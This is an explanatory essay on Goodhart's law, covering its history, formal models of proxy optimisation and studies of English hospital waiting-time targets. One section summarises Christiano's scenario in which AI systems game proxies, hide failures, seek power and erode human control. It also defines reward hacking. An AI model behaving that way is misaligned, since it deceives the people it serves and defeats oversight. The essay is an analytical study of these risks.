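# Goodhart's law in society: what happens when measures become goals, and whether AI makes it worse

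## Goodhart's law and the worry about AI

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop reflecting what it stands for once rewards or penalties depend on it. The British economist Charles Goodhart coined it in 1975, half as a joke, in a discussion of monetary policy. Others have since applied it to schools, hospitals, police forces and scientific research. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) took it up because they train many of their systems to raise a numerical score, which is also a measure. Some of them fear that AI will let institutions pursue bad measures so hard, and in so many areas of life, that people can no longer change course.

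A parent wants a child to read well. That goal is hard to observe, so the parent counts finished books instead. The count is a proxy, a measurable quantity that takes the place of a goal that is harder to measure. It is a decent proxy at first, since children who read well tend to finish more books. Then the parent offers a pound per book, and the proxy becomes a target. The child reads more for a week or two, then realises that picture books earn as much as novels and that nobody checks whether he reached the last page. Exploiting either fact is gaming, which means raising a proxy in ways that do not serve the goal, including by falsifying records. The count keeps climbing, but the parent can no longer learn much from it about how well the child reads.

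Targets can also cause harm without any cheating. An honest child who is paid a pound a book may read so fast that he stops taking the books in. This is overoptimisation, which means raising the proxy past the point where further gains in it serve the goal. The extra reading may also take time from sleep or piano practice, which the count doesn't measure, and this kind of harm is called collateral damage. Paying for books may still be a good idea, because a child who would otherwise have read nothing all summer could become a better reader even if he skims many of the books and lies about a few. The net effect of a target is all its gains and harms compared with what would have happened without it, so an example of cheating isn't enough to establish whether the target helped overall.

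### Where the law comes from

In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation, and many chose the quantity of money as a more manageable intermediate target. Money can be counted in several ways, from narrow measures that include little more than cash to broad ones that include bank deposits. Each country picked the measure that had until then moved most steadily with incomes, and hence with inflation. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted by a blog on central banking, Goodhart recalls that many of these statistical relationships had broken down by 1975. The oil shock and the property crash of 1973–74 would have weakened some of them anyway, but he was struck that the breakdowns looked worst in the measures the authorities had chosen as targets.

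This is suggestive rather than conclusive. Whoever picks the measure with the best record picks partly on luck, so the measure would do somewhat worse afterwards even if nobody put any pressure on it. Goodhart himself did not claim much for his observation. At a conference in Sydney that July, he remarked that any statistical regularity economists have observed "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia published the conference volumes, which included two of his papers, the following year. He later called the line a humorous throwaway based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. As late as 2003, the author note in Friedman and Goodhart's *Money, Inflation and the Constitutional Position of the Central Bank* listed it among his "less serious" pieces.

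Goodhart's joke rests on two mechanisms. First, people whose conduct an authority is trying to control have a reason to change what they do to meet the target. This is the core of the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that past relationships mislead policymakers because people adjust when policy changes. Second, Goodhart added that the authorities have an incentive too. Once they have set a target, they want to show that they met it, so they may change their own behaviour, or ignore it when they notice somebody manipulating the result. For example, a parent who has boasted to the grandparents about the reading scheme may not check closely whether the child has taken in the books.

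Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on how to evaluate social programmes, formulated a similar law, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) acknowledge in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that his arguably came first. Campbell wrote about social indicators such as crime rates and test scores. He argued that the more officials use such an indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. Unlike Goodhart's sentence, which covers only the loss of a reliable statistic, Campbell's law also covers damage to the work itself, which is usually what people care about.

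Campbell gave the example of Soviet planners, who had several serviceable indices of factory output until they turned them into official goals. A nail factory with a target for weight would then make its largest nails, and one with a target for the number of items would make its smallest, regardless of which nails people needed. Another of his examples was Vietnam, where the American military began counting enemy bodies as a more sober replacement for inflated casualty estimates. Commanders then judged battalions by the count, so units began aiming to have bodies to report. Campbell even traced the My Lai massacre to that pressure.

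Campbell took this evidence seriously but admitted that most of it was anecdotal. He also knew of exceptions. People in Chicago trusted the census more than the vote totals, even though elections there had many safeguards and the census had hardly any. He attributed this to the fact that votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, while census figures had until recently decided very little. But the cost-of-living index also seemed relatively immune to distortion, even though it was used in political decisions, and Campbell wanted researchers to find out why.

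The most quoted version of the law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes not from Goodhart but from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997), in *‘Improving ratings’*, her comment on the spread of audit through British universities. FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, an entry in a glossary for researchers, links the line to examination performance. Hoskin (1996) had already written in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure".

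Strathern's sentence is catchier than Goodhart's but also claims more. Goodhart described a tendency under pressure, whereas Strathern's wording, taken literally, means that every measure becomes useless as soon as it is made a target. The cost-of-living index is enough to refute that. Goodhart's weaker claim is defensible, though the strength of the tendency differs from one measure to another. Manheim and Garrabrant suspect that wide use has made the term ambiguous, and they divide the law into several distinct ways in which optimizing for a metric can stop helping or start to do harm.

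### "You get what you measure"

Campbell expected the problem to get worse as quantitative evaluation became more common. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), took a similar idea much further in *What failure looks like* (2019). The first half of the post, headed "You get what you measure", involves no malicious system. Christiano was writing against the stock picture of AI catastrophe, in which such a system surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everybody.

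It begins with a difference that exists even without AI. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages, see which work and send more of those. If the campaigner instead wants to help Bob figure out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he hopes for, trial and error is little use, because there is no quick result to learn from. She has to understand what she is doing and why it should turn out well. Similarly, it is easier to cut reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to raise reported life satisfaction than to help somebody live a good life.

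Machine learning widens this difference. It searches enormous numbers of possible actions for the ones that score best, so it helps most where there is a score. Christiano expects this to amplify institutions' existing bias towards what can be measured.

People will want to use such power, so they will choose proxies for what they care about and have AI systems optimize them, such as profit for a company, or complaints and the public's reported sense of security for a police force. Sam Clarke's *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (2020), a reconstruction of Christiano's argument, spells out the next step, in which people give the systems more and more influence until those running law enforcement, for example, may be making all the decisions.

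In Christiano's telling, the proxies then stop tracking the goals. Profits come increasingly from manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and complaints fall because the police suppress them and hide their own failures. (When an AI system scores well on its training or test measure without doing the intended task, researchers call this form of gaming reward hacking.) For a while people manage by improving the proxies and forbidding the worst abuses. Eventually the system grows too complex for people to repair by reasoning, so they use trial and error for the repairs too, and that process again selects for something easy to measure.

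In the scenario Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", people can no longer take back influence by the time they want to. Millions of systems that pursue simple goals work against any large reform, and a state that slows down falls behind its rivals economically and militarily. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, because they really do get richer for a time, and well-informed people can argue in good faith over whether the AI systems' purposes are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Human values survive as one force among many, and not an especially strong one.

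The second half of Christiano's post concerns power-seeking AI, which gains or keeps influence against human wishes because influence helps it reach its objective. He says there is no clear line between this danger and the first. Still, the first could progress a long way even if AI systems only raised the numbers people gave them.

The scenario assumes that developers have not solved what Christiano calls intent alignment, meaning that they cannot make AI reliably try to do what its users intend. In the discussion under the post, however, he said his median expectation was that people will solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. The scenario also assumes that AI runs a very large part of the economy. The post never quite states this, but Clarke infers it from one of Christiano's comments and from the jobs AI does in the scenario, such as running corporations and law enforcement.

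Together, the assumptions describe a rather particular world in which AI is dependable enough for people to hand it their police and companies, yet still unable to pursue anything people cannot easily measure. Clarke accepts that reading and also worries that the scenario could come about even with intent alignment solved, but leaves that possibility for another time.

### Four claims, not one

The worry about AI and Goodhart's law combines four claims: that targets do harm on balance, that AI increases the harm, that the harm becomes permanent, and that it amounts to an existential catastrophe. Each claim needs its own evidence, because each could be true while the next is false.

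The usual evidence that targets do harm on balance consists of cases like Campbell's, which show gaming and distortion. They seldom show what the same factory or school would have done with no target, or with a different one, and without that comparison nobody knows the net effect. The harm can still seem too obvious to need an argument. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, commenting under Christiano's post, asked whether the post was a forecast at all or just a description of current events.

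Tobias Baumann argued in the same discussion that AI need not make matters worse, even if targets do more harm than good today. People and organisations already chase what is easy to measure, he wrote, and a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure too. Christiano conceded that AI need not favour what is measurable. He was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong, given that machine learning mostly means trying things and doing more of what works. His answer is reasonable, but the question still has to be settled by observation, by comparing institutions that use AI with similar ones that do not. An experiment in which a model cheats on its test shows that the hazard is real, but it is weak evidence of whether people under the same target would have cheated less.

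Permanence is a much stronger claim. Lock-in means that a state of affairs has become permanent or nearly impossible to change, so a bad target that is abolished after twenty years doesn't count. Carl Shulman, a researcher who also replied to Christiano, doubted that the scenario's in-between world could last. He thought that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage, while people who had lost the power to do that would go on to lose nearly all control over the future. Clarke cautiously disagrees and proposes five mechanisms that could keep such a world in place, including competition between the organisations that use AI and resistance by the AI systems themselves.

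An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, so permanence alone is not enough. Britain will probably always drive on the left, for example, at no great cost. As Clarke points out, AI systems do not directly cause extinction in "You get what you measure", so the scenario qualifies in its own right only if it locks in a world that falls far short of what was possible. Clarke found it unclear how bad that world would be. It could range from one where humans slowly die out, much as insects do now, to one much better than the present, because people kept correcting the proxies until they captured much of what people value. Clarke thinks Christiano had in mind something in between, a world better than today's but in which humanity can use only a hundredth of the resources it might have had. Such a world could still count as an existential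 catastrophe under the definition, even if it were pleasant to live in.

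## Why pushing a measure too far defeats its purpose

A numerical example shows how a target can do harm even when people pursue it honestly. Suppose a school has 100 hours of teaching a week. It spends x hours on practice for a reading test, which inspectors count, and the remaining y hours on discussion, music and other work they don't count. Suppose the true value of the school's work is √x + √y. The square roots give each kind of work diminishing returns, so the first hour adds much more value than the ninetieth.

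The school starts with 10 hours of test practice and 90 of everything else, which gives a value of 12.65. Then the inspectors make x a target. As teachers move hours into test practice, the value climbs to 14.14 at x = 50, where both kinds of work get the same time. After that the value falls, although the proxy keeps rising. The value is back at 12.65 when x reaches 90, and down to 10 when test practice fills the whole week.

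So one target can help and then harm, and overoptimisation may start long before the net effect turns negative. Here it starts at 50 hours, but the net effect stays positive until 90. At 70 hours, when the value is 13.84, a visitor could truthfully report both that the school is overdoing the test and that it is better than it used to be. Moving the last ten hours does the most damage, losing 2.65, compared with the 1.49 gained by moving the first 40. More than a third of that loss comes from giving up the last hour of uncounted work.

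The result also depends on where the school starts. If it already split its week evenly, moving any hours would make it worse off. Without diminishing returns, there would be no turning point. If the value were simply x + y, the school could move all its hours and be no better or worse off.

### Why people move the hours

The example assumes that teachers will follow the target. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out when workers do this and what an employer should do about it. In their model, a worker divides his effort between several tasks. The employer benefits from all of them but sees only imperfect signals of some, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus based on those signals. Most earlier models had a single task, so the main drawback of a bonus was that it exposed a cautious worker to bad luck. With several tasks, a bonus also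 affects how the worker divides his effort between them.

In their sharpest result, a homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the builder finds an hour of either kind of work equally tiring, that he will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and that the job is worthless if he completely neglects the unmeasured part. The best contract then pays a fixed wage and no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. On a fixed wage he has no reason to prefer one task to the other, so he does what the homeowner asks. Even a small bonus for punctuality would lead him to put all his effort into finishing on time, just as a small bonus would take the school straight to x = 100.

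Real workers are rarely so indifferent. A teacher who loves music will stop well short of 100 hours of test practice, and Holmstrom and Milgrom themselves assume that teachers do some unmeasured work without being paid extra for it. For that case, with one measured task and one unmeasured one, they derive the best bonus:

bonus = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more measured work, and B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work. The C terms describe how much harder further effort becomes for the worker as he does more, and the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured work he drops for each extra unit of measured work. The numerator is therefore the employer's gain from measured work minus his loss from unmeasured work. The denominator reduces the bonus if the worker dislikes risk (r) and the measure is noisy (σ²).

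If the tasks compete strongly enough, the best bonus is zero or even negative. If they support each other, C₁₂ is negative and the best bonus is larger. For example, if children who read fluently are also easier to teach to argue, rewarding a school for reading would improve its discussions too. The formula therefore shows where targets are useful as well as where they do harm. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing the jobs, so that one teacher covers basic skills for a bonus and another teaches thinking on a fixed wage.

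As evidence, they point out that makers of electronic components tended to employ their own sales staff rather than independent agents when individual sales were hard to measure. In fast food, franchisees paid at most 10% of their sales in royalties and kept the rest, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive. These patterns fit the model but don't show how much harm a bonus would have done. They also suggest that many employers already avoid strong rewards where much of the work is unmeasured, so the model's worst cases may be less common in practice than in theory.

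Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a case of outright gaming. In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography pupils the answers to a statewide test of basic skills to improve her own performance rating.

### Four ways to lose the link

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several can operate at once.

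Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever people select on an imperfect proxy. Suppose a university admits students by an exam score that is the sum of ability and luck, which are independent and each follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). The top 1% of applicants then average 3.77 on the exam but only 1.88 in ability, because the highest scorers were probably both able and lucky. The exam is still well worth using, since admitting people at random would give an average ability of 0, and even a perfect test of ability would give only 2.67.

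*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of intelligent agents, gives the example of a basketball team that picks players by height alone. It recommends Bayes' rule as the remedy, which for the university means halving every score to get the expected ability. The university then has more realistic expectations but admits the same students, since halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged. The correction improves the choice only if luck affects some scores more than others, for example if some applicants took one exam and others took five.

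In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Suppose a health ministry finds that hospitals with fuller beds treat more patients for the same money. This may be true of hospitals between 60% and 85% full, but at 99% the next ambulance has nowhere to unload. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the relationship may really change beyond some boundary, as it does here, or the formula may just be a simplification that was accurate enough in the middle of the range. Likewise, a ministry with records only from schools that did 10 to 40 hours of test practice would find that practice and value rose together, and its data would not show the turn at 50 hours. This makes extremal Goodhart much harder to anticipate than the luck in an exam.

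Causal Goodhart occurs when the person using a measure intervenes in a way that changes what the measure reflects. Manheim and Garrabrant describe pupils who take two tests. Their scores on the two are correlated partly because some pupils are better at taking tests. If the teacher trains everyone in exam technique, scores may rise on both tests, but each score will predict the other less well. The teacher could also simply alter the marks, which changes the scores without improving learning. In both cases, the teacher may know exactly how test scores come about and still weaken them as a measure by intervening.

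Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with aims of their own. The usual example is a bounty on dead cobras that the British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid, which led people to breed cobras and kill them for the money (Manheim and Garrabrant also say "supposed"). People can also exploit a measure without a bounty, as long as they know how officials will use it. If a ministry funds whichever projects score best on a published formula, a lobbyist can design his client's project around the formula. Altering a school's marks is causal Goodhart if the school does it, but adversarial Goodhart if a teacher does it behind the school's back.

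These mechanisms don't always do the same damage. Luck in the exam leads the university to overestimate its students but doesn't make them worse. Altering marks destroys information but may not affect learning. The cobra bounty, if the story is true, left India with more cobras than before.

### How hard to select

The exam in the example cannot backfire, however strict the university becomes, because the bell curve makes enormous luck extremely rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies what happens under other assumptions. It also treats the proxy as the goal plus an independent error, and examines what happens to the goal as selection by proxy score becomes stricter. The result depends on the tails of the distributions of the goal and the error, that is, on how often very large values occur. They almost never occur under a normal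 distribution, while under a power law, which roughly describes the size of cities and fortunes, they are rare but can be many times larger than ordinary values.

When the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the goal keeps rising as selection on the proxy gets stronger. The correlation between proxy and goal among the selected options shrinks towards zero, but very slowly. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this outcome benign and shows that it holds even if the error is related to the goal, provided that the goal varies more than the error does. That condition ensures that the proxy and the goal were positively correlated before selection.

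When the goal has a limited range and the error has a somewhat heavier tail, called exponential, stricter selection improves the goal at first. The goal then levels off, and further selection neither helps nor harms it.

When a measure's error follows a power law and the goal is limited, selecting harder on the measure first raises the goal, then brings it back down to, but not below, the level random choice would give. Suppose a university ranks job applicants by a score that clerks type in by hand, and clerks occasionally add three zeros by mistake. Applicants differ only so much in quality, so the highest scores all come from typing errors, which are equally likely for good and bad applicants. Hiring only from the very top of the list is therefore no better than hiring at random, and much worse than hiring from anywhere in the top tenth.

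During this decline, the weaker applicants among those who pass the threshold can even tend to have higher scores than the stronger ones. A weak applicant needs a larger error than a strong one to reach a very high threshold, and power-law errors large enough to clear it tend to do so by a wide margin.

If the goal has the heavier tail, however, the proxy becomes more reliable as selection gets stricter. This may be true of a prize committee judging scientific discoveries. If a few discoveries are worth thousands of times more than the typical one, and the committee's mistakes are smaller than that, a discovery that gets an extraordinary score is probably one of those few.

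El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb for the dangerous cases: the fraction of options selected should be no smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal before any selection. A correlation of 0.9, which is high for social science, allows selecting roughly the top half. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is not a general law. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave both goal and error a power law, with the heavier tail on the error, the harm in their example began only at about one option in four million, whereas the rule would have set the limit near one in 256.

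All of these results except the extension of the benign case assume that the error is independent of the goal. Without that assumption, outcomes can be much worse. Suppose sound companies misstate their profits by modest amounts, while failing ones usually understate theirs slightly and occasionally report a huge fictional profit. The errors could average zero and have the same variance in both groups, yet an investor who bought only the companies with the very highest reported profits would end up owning the failing ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that in a setting of this kind, where the most extreme errors occur among the worst options and there is no limit to how bad an option can be, the expected outcome gets worse without limit as selection becomes stricter.

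Majka and El-Mhamdi add an example in which selection drives the goal to zero, the lowest value it can take. The goal reaches zero faster when the error has a lighter tail, the opposite of what one would expect from the case where the error is independent of the goal. So it matters whether the largest errors belong to the worst options, as well as whether the tail is heavy. The worst options seem likely to have the largest errors wherever the people with the most to hide supply the figures.

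A toy simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrates how a measure can fail in this way. An algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards what he has already seen, and the designers' measure underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the correlation between the measure and the goal was fairly high, at 0.8. But the algorithm that scored highest on the measure, with 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, while the best candidate scored 56,539 on the goal. This is not compelling evidence about real systems, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang acknowledge, since they chose the size of the designers' mistake themselves.

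Nobody knows how heavy the tails are for most social measures, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies to find out. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers of general-purpose AI cannot locate the breaking point in advance and should therefore limit how hard they optimise. This uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that any particular target has already been pushed too far.

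### When the proxy leaves something out

In the tail results, the proxy is a noisy version of the whole goal, but the inspectors' proxy in the school example measures one part of the goal exactly and omits the rest. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general theorem about proxies of this second kind. The paper is about a person who gives a robot an incomplete objective, but the mathematics applies equally to a ministry and its schools.

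Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the world as a list of attributes, where more of any one is better if the rest stay the same. Because resources are limited, the optimiser cannot keep increasing all of them. The proxy covers some attributes and omits at least one, it never changes, and the optimiser raises it as far as possible. They first show that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above that value, the optimiser could reduce it, use the freed resources to increase a counted attribute and raise the proxy further, so the process would not have settled. This is why the school in the example ends with no uncounted hours.

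An omitted attribute can reach its minimum without causing a disaster, because it may not have mattered much. The main theorem therefore adds two conditions. The first is a mathematical property called compactness, which here means roughly that moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. If both hold, fully pursuing the proxy eventually pushes true value below any given level.

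Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website whose operators care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but can measure only two of the four. Optimising any two of them for long enough leaves the website worse off than at the start.

Teachers can't spend fewer than zero hours on music, so the value in the school example never drops below 10. Losses can be unlimited, as in the theorem, only if an omitted attribute can keep getting worse, as debt or river pollution can.

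The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the result about omitted attributes but thinks compactness is the wrong condition for explaining why proxies fail. It is too weak because the theorem doesn't establish that the lowest possible values really are low. In Neth's example, value is the sum of happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can be negative, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. An optimiser that maximises only happiness ends at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. This is a loss if the world started at (3, 3), with a value of 6, but a small gain if it started at (2, 2), with a value of 4. Compactness holds in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference.

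Neth also argues that compactness is too strong, because it rules out any measure of value with a lowest possible level. There is a limit to how bad a school can get, for example, but a target could still ruin it.

Neth proposes a simpler condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some feature the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Pursuing the proxy fully must then leave things worse than doing nothing. The school meets this condition if it does at least a little of both kinds of work, because its value without uncounted work is at most 10, and any mixture of the two is worth more than that.

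This is an improvement because it ties the harm to a question one can ask about an actual institution. Neth considers the condition plausible because the world is already at least somewhat well-rounded. That seems right for a decent school, but less so for one that is failing at exactly what the target measures. If the school had started with no reading practice, its initial value would have been 10, and the inspectors could have pushed reading practice to 100 hours and left the school no worse off.

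### What real institutions do differently

Actual Balance concerns only the end of the process, which institutions seldom reach. Neth acknowledges that the results describe the long run and don't show how soon the harm occurs. In the school example, a target that stopped at 80 hours would leave a value of 13.42, which is still better than having no target. The assumption that an institution pursues its target to the end is false whenever staff care about uncounted work, managers cap the target, or somebody replaces the proxy, although an institution that stops may lose out to its competitors.

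Institutions also have slack, which makes targets look better than in a model where every hour is already in use. Suppose the teachers had been working only 80 productive hours, 10 on test practice and 70 on everything else, for a value of 11.53. If the target gets them to put the 20 idle hours into test practice, the value rises to 13.84 without taking time from anything else. The strict trade-off between counted and uncounted work also fails if the two support each other, as in the formula for the best bonus.

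Rules can also protect what the target leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a proxy becomes safe if the optimiser has to hold constant every attribute the proxy omits. Taken literally, this would keep the school at its original 12.65, because it could not move a single hour. A looser rule that reserved 20 hours a week for other subjects would do better, since the school could not go beyond 80 hours of practice. But such a rule protects only the hours, and a teacher under enough pressure may use the music lesson to teach spelling.

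Other simplifications make the models too optimistic. In the theorem about omitted attributes, the things counted are real goods, so raising the proxy always brings some benefit. Falsified records bring no benefit and take up time, so an institution with a lot of gaming may reach the harmful range much earlier than you would expect from its figures. Neth's model also leaves out strategic behaviour, uncertainty and events unrelated to the target.

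Revising the proxy along the way would avoid much of the trouble. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the optimiser can continue to improve the world if people keep updating the proxy to cover the attributes that currently matter most, and hold the others constant or at least prevent waste. Changes must be slow enough for people to react. Neth objects that this requires measuring every attribute and how much each one matters, and people who could do that would have little need for a proxy.

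Neth prefers a more modest policy of pursuing the best available proxy until things start to get worse, then stopping and looking for a better one. This requires only a sense of whether true value is rising or falling, but even that can be hard to get. Changes may take years to appear, and something unrelated may have caused them. The inspectors would have to notice that the school had peaked at 50 hours while the only number they collect was still rising.

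## What targets did in hospitals, schools and policing

To find the net effect of a target, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. Suppose a government sets a target for hospital waits, and the average wait falls from 60 days to 50. If waits would otherwise have risen to 65 days, the target shortened them by 15 days. If new operating theatres would have cut them to 45 anyway, the target added five days. Researchers can't observe the same hospitals both with and without the target, so they find similar hospitals that had none, measure how waits changed in each group, and subtract one change from the other. Economists call this difference-in-differences. It assumes that waits in the two groups would have changed by the same amount if neither had had a target. Researchers can't prove that, but they can check whether waits in the two groups moved together before the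 target was introduced.

Hospitals without targets usually let doctors and managers decide whom to treat first. Staff may favour the work they find most interesting, or the patient who complains loudest, and nobody outside may notice. In the 1990s, before England had the targets described below, the children's heart surgery unit at the Bristol Royal Infirmary had a very high death rate. Bevan and Hood's *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006) recalls that the official inquiry found the people involved were neither bad nor uncaring. Because scandals also happened without targets, a scandal at a hospital that has targets was not necessarily caused by them.

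Staff can respond to a target, such as a limit on hospital waiting times, in three ways, often all at once. They can make a real improvement, for example by opening an operating theatre on Saturdays. They can move effort away from work that the target doesn't count, for example by cancelling check-ups to make room for new patients. Or they can game the figures, for example by taking patients off the list just before they become overdue. The recorded wait gets shorter in all three cases, so a good study also measures outcomes that the target leaves out, such as deaths.

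### Hospital waiting lists

In 2000 the English government set out to end very long waits for non-emergency hospital treatment. It set a maximum wait of 18 months from March 2001 and lowered the limit in steps to six months by December 2005. It measured each wait from a specialist's decision to admit the patient until the patient was admitted. From 2001 the government also gave every hospital trust (a local group of hospitals under one management) a yearly rating of zero to three stars, which depended heavily on waiting times. Six of the twelve trusts that got no stars in the first year lost their chief executives, and the regime became known as "targets and terror".

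Scotland took charge of its own health service in 1999. It kept a 12-month waiting-time guarantee but did not publish each hospital's waits or punish managers for long ones. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) used Scotland as the comparison and estimated that the English targets cut the average wait by 13 days. The longest waits fell most, with a reduction of 55 days at the 90th percentile, the wait that only one patient in ten exceeds.

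The regression behind these figures implies that the average English wait fell by only four or five days, while the average Scottish wait rose by about eight. Nearly two thirds of the estimated benefit depends on the assumption that English waits would have lengthened as Scottish ones did. That assumption is plausible because the two countries had similar trends before the targets, and waits in Wales and Northern Ireland later followed much the same path as Scotland's. Still, someone who compared only the English averages before and after the targets would have thought they achieved little.

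Most of the improvement seems to have been real. Compared with Scotland, English hospitals admitted 11% more non-emergency patients, without sending patients home sooner or admitting fewer emergencies. Death rates within 30 days of admission also fell relative to Scotland, by 0.33 percentage points for all patients and by 2.1 points for heart attack patients. But the targets may not have caused this fall. When Propper and colleagues compared English hospitals with one another, deaths were neither lower nor higher where the pressure from the target was greater.

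The same comparison did reveal some manipulation of the lists. Hospitals could suspend patients who were unfit or unavailable for treatment, which stopped the count of their waiting time, or remove them from the list. Propper and colleagues measured pressure as the share of waiting patients who would exceed the limit unless treated within three months. When this share rose by one percentage point, the average hospital admitted about 40 more patients in a quarter, but it also removed about 14 more from the list and suspended about eight more.

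Propper and colleagues conclude that this was either sensible housekeeping or too small to affect patients' health overall. They admit that their health measures cover only people whom hospitals treated. If a hospital wrongly took a woman off its list and she spent another year limping, the death rates would not reflect her case.

*Naming and shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) compared hospital waiting times in England and Wales. Wales also had targets but did not rank its hospitals publicly, and managers there thought that missing a target would bring them extra money. Health spending per person rose by similar amounts in both countries, so money alone can't explain why waits diverged. For an English trust with a typical waiting list, the 18-, 15- and 12-month targets eliminated waits above each limit, and the nine-month target cut the number of patients waiting between nine and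 12 months by two thirds. Some of the fall began a year or two before a limit took effect, which is consistent with managers preparing for it.

At first, however, some patients waited longer as a result. The number who had been waiting between three and nine months rose after the first two targets, which suggests that hospitals treated the people closest to the limit and left others until they approached it. Besley and colleagues estimate that this reshuffling lengthened the average wait by up to a month in the first two years. The effect had disappeared by the fourth year.

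The Scottish comparison shows less of this. Patients with the shortest waits waited about a day longer because of the targets, but Propper and colleagues found no sign that hospitals under more pressure delayed urgent cases. The two studies can both be right, because a hospital could leave most people with a bad knee waiting a few months longer while admitting every urgent patient on time.

Neither comparison found much harm to the quality of care, but a later study did. Elkomy and Cookson studied 161 English trusts. *You Don't Always Get What You Want*, a summary by the health economics research organisation OHE, reports that shorter average waits were associated with more patients returning to hospital within 28 days. Hospitals may have freed beds by discharging people too early. But patients in trusts with shorter waits also reported larger gains in health, so perhaps some trusts became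 more efficient while others cut corners. These are only associations, and they don't show what the same trusts would have done without a target.

### The four-hour limit

From 2004, England also required hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival, a share the government later lowered to 95%. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the overall target in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, while it received an average of $140 per emergency patient. The four-hour limit applied to all of England, and nobody had kept systematic records of earlier waits, so researchers had no obvious comparison.

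Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, addressed this with a method called bunching. Without a limit, the number of patients leaving should change smoothly from one ten-minute interval to the next, but it jumps just before four hours and drops right after. In an earlier version of the paper, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018) fitted a smooth curve to the patients who left within three hours or after more than six hours and 40 minutes, assuming that the limit did not affect them. They then extended the curve across the gap to estimate how many patients would have left at each time without the limit. The difference between the curve and the actual numbers shows how many patients left earlier because of the limit. In the published version, affected patients spent 21 minutes less in the department.

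Estimating the four-hour limit's effect on deaths requires allowing for how sick the patients were. Those who would have stayed five hours are usually sicker than those who would have left after three and a half. If the limit makes them leave just before four hours, the death rate among patients leaving then rises, even if the hurry did no harm. Suppose that of every 100 patients who leave in the fourth hour, 80 would have left then anyway and 20 would have stayed longer. If 2.5% of the 80 and 4.5% of the 20 would normally die within 30 days, we would expect 2.9 deaths. If there are only 2.5, the limit has reduced deaths by about 14%.

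The numbers in that example are invented, but Gruber and colleagues also found 14%. They found, too, that the limit led doctors to treat patients more intensively and admit more of them. In the earlier version, which covers nearly 25 million visits between 2011 and 2013, admissions among affected patients rose by 12%. The additional patients got hardly any treatment on the wards, so doctors seem to have admitted many of them to meet the limit. A target can therefore encourage gaming even in a department where it also saves lives.

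The result assumes that the patients doctors hurried through were no healthier than the late patients they didn't hurry. If doctors had picked the easier cases, deaths before the limit would have looked low even if speed made no difference. Gruber and colleagues checked this by comparing characteristics that a hospital cannot change. The two groups were about the same age and equally likely to have come by ambulance, although slightly more of the hurried patients were women. This is reassuring but not decisive, because age, sex and arrival by ambulance together explained only 6% of the variation in deaths, and doctors can learn far more about how ill a patient is by looking at her.

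Differences between patients provide better evidence. Patients with the most dangerous diagnoses had the largest reductions in waiting and the largest falls in deaths, but no larger rise in admissions than other patients. When the wards were crowded, the limit's effect on admissions changed, but its effect on deaths stayed about the same. Both patterns suggest that the shorter waits, rather than the additional admissions, saved lives.

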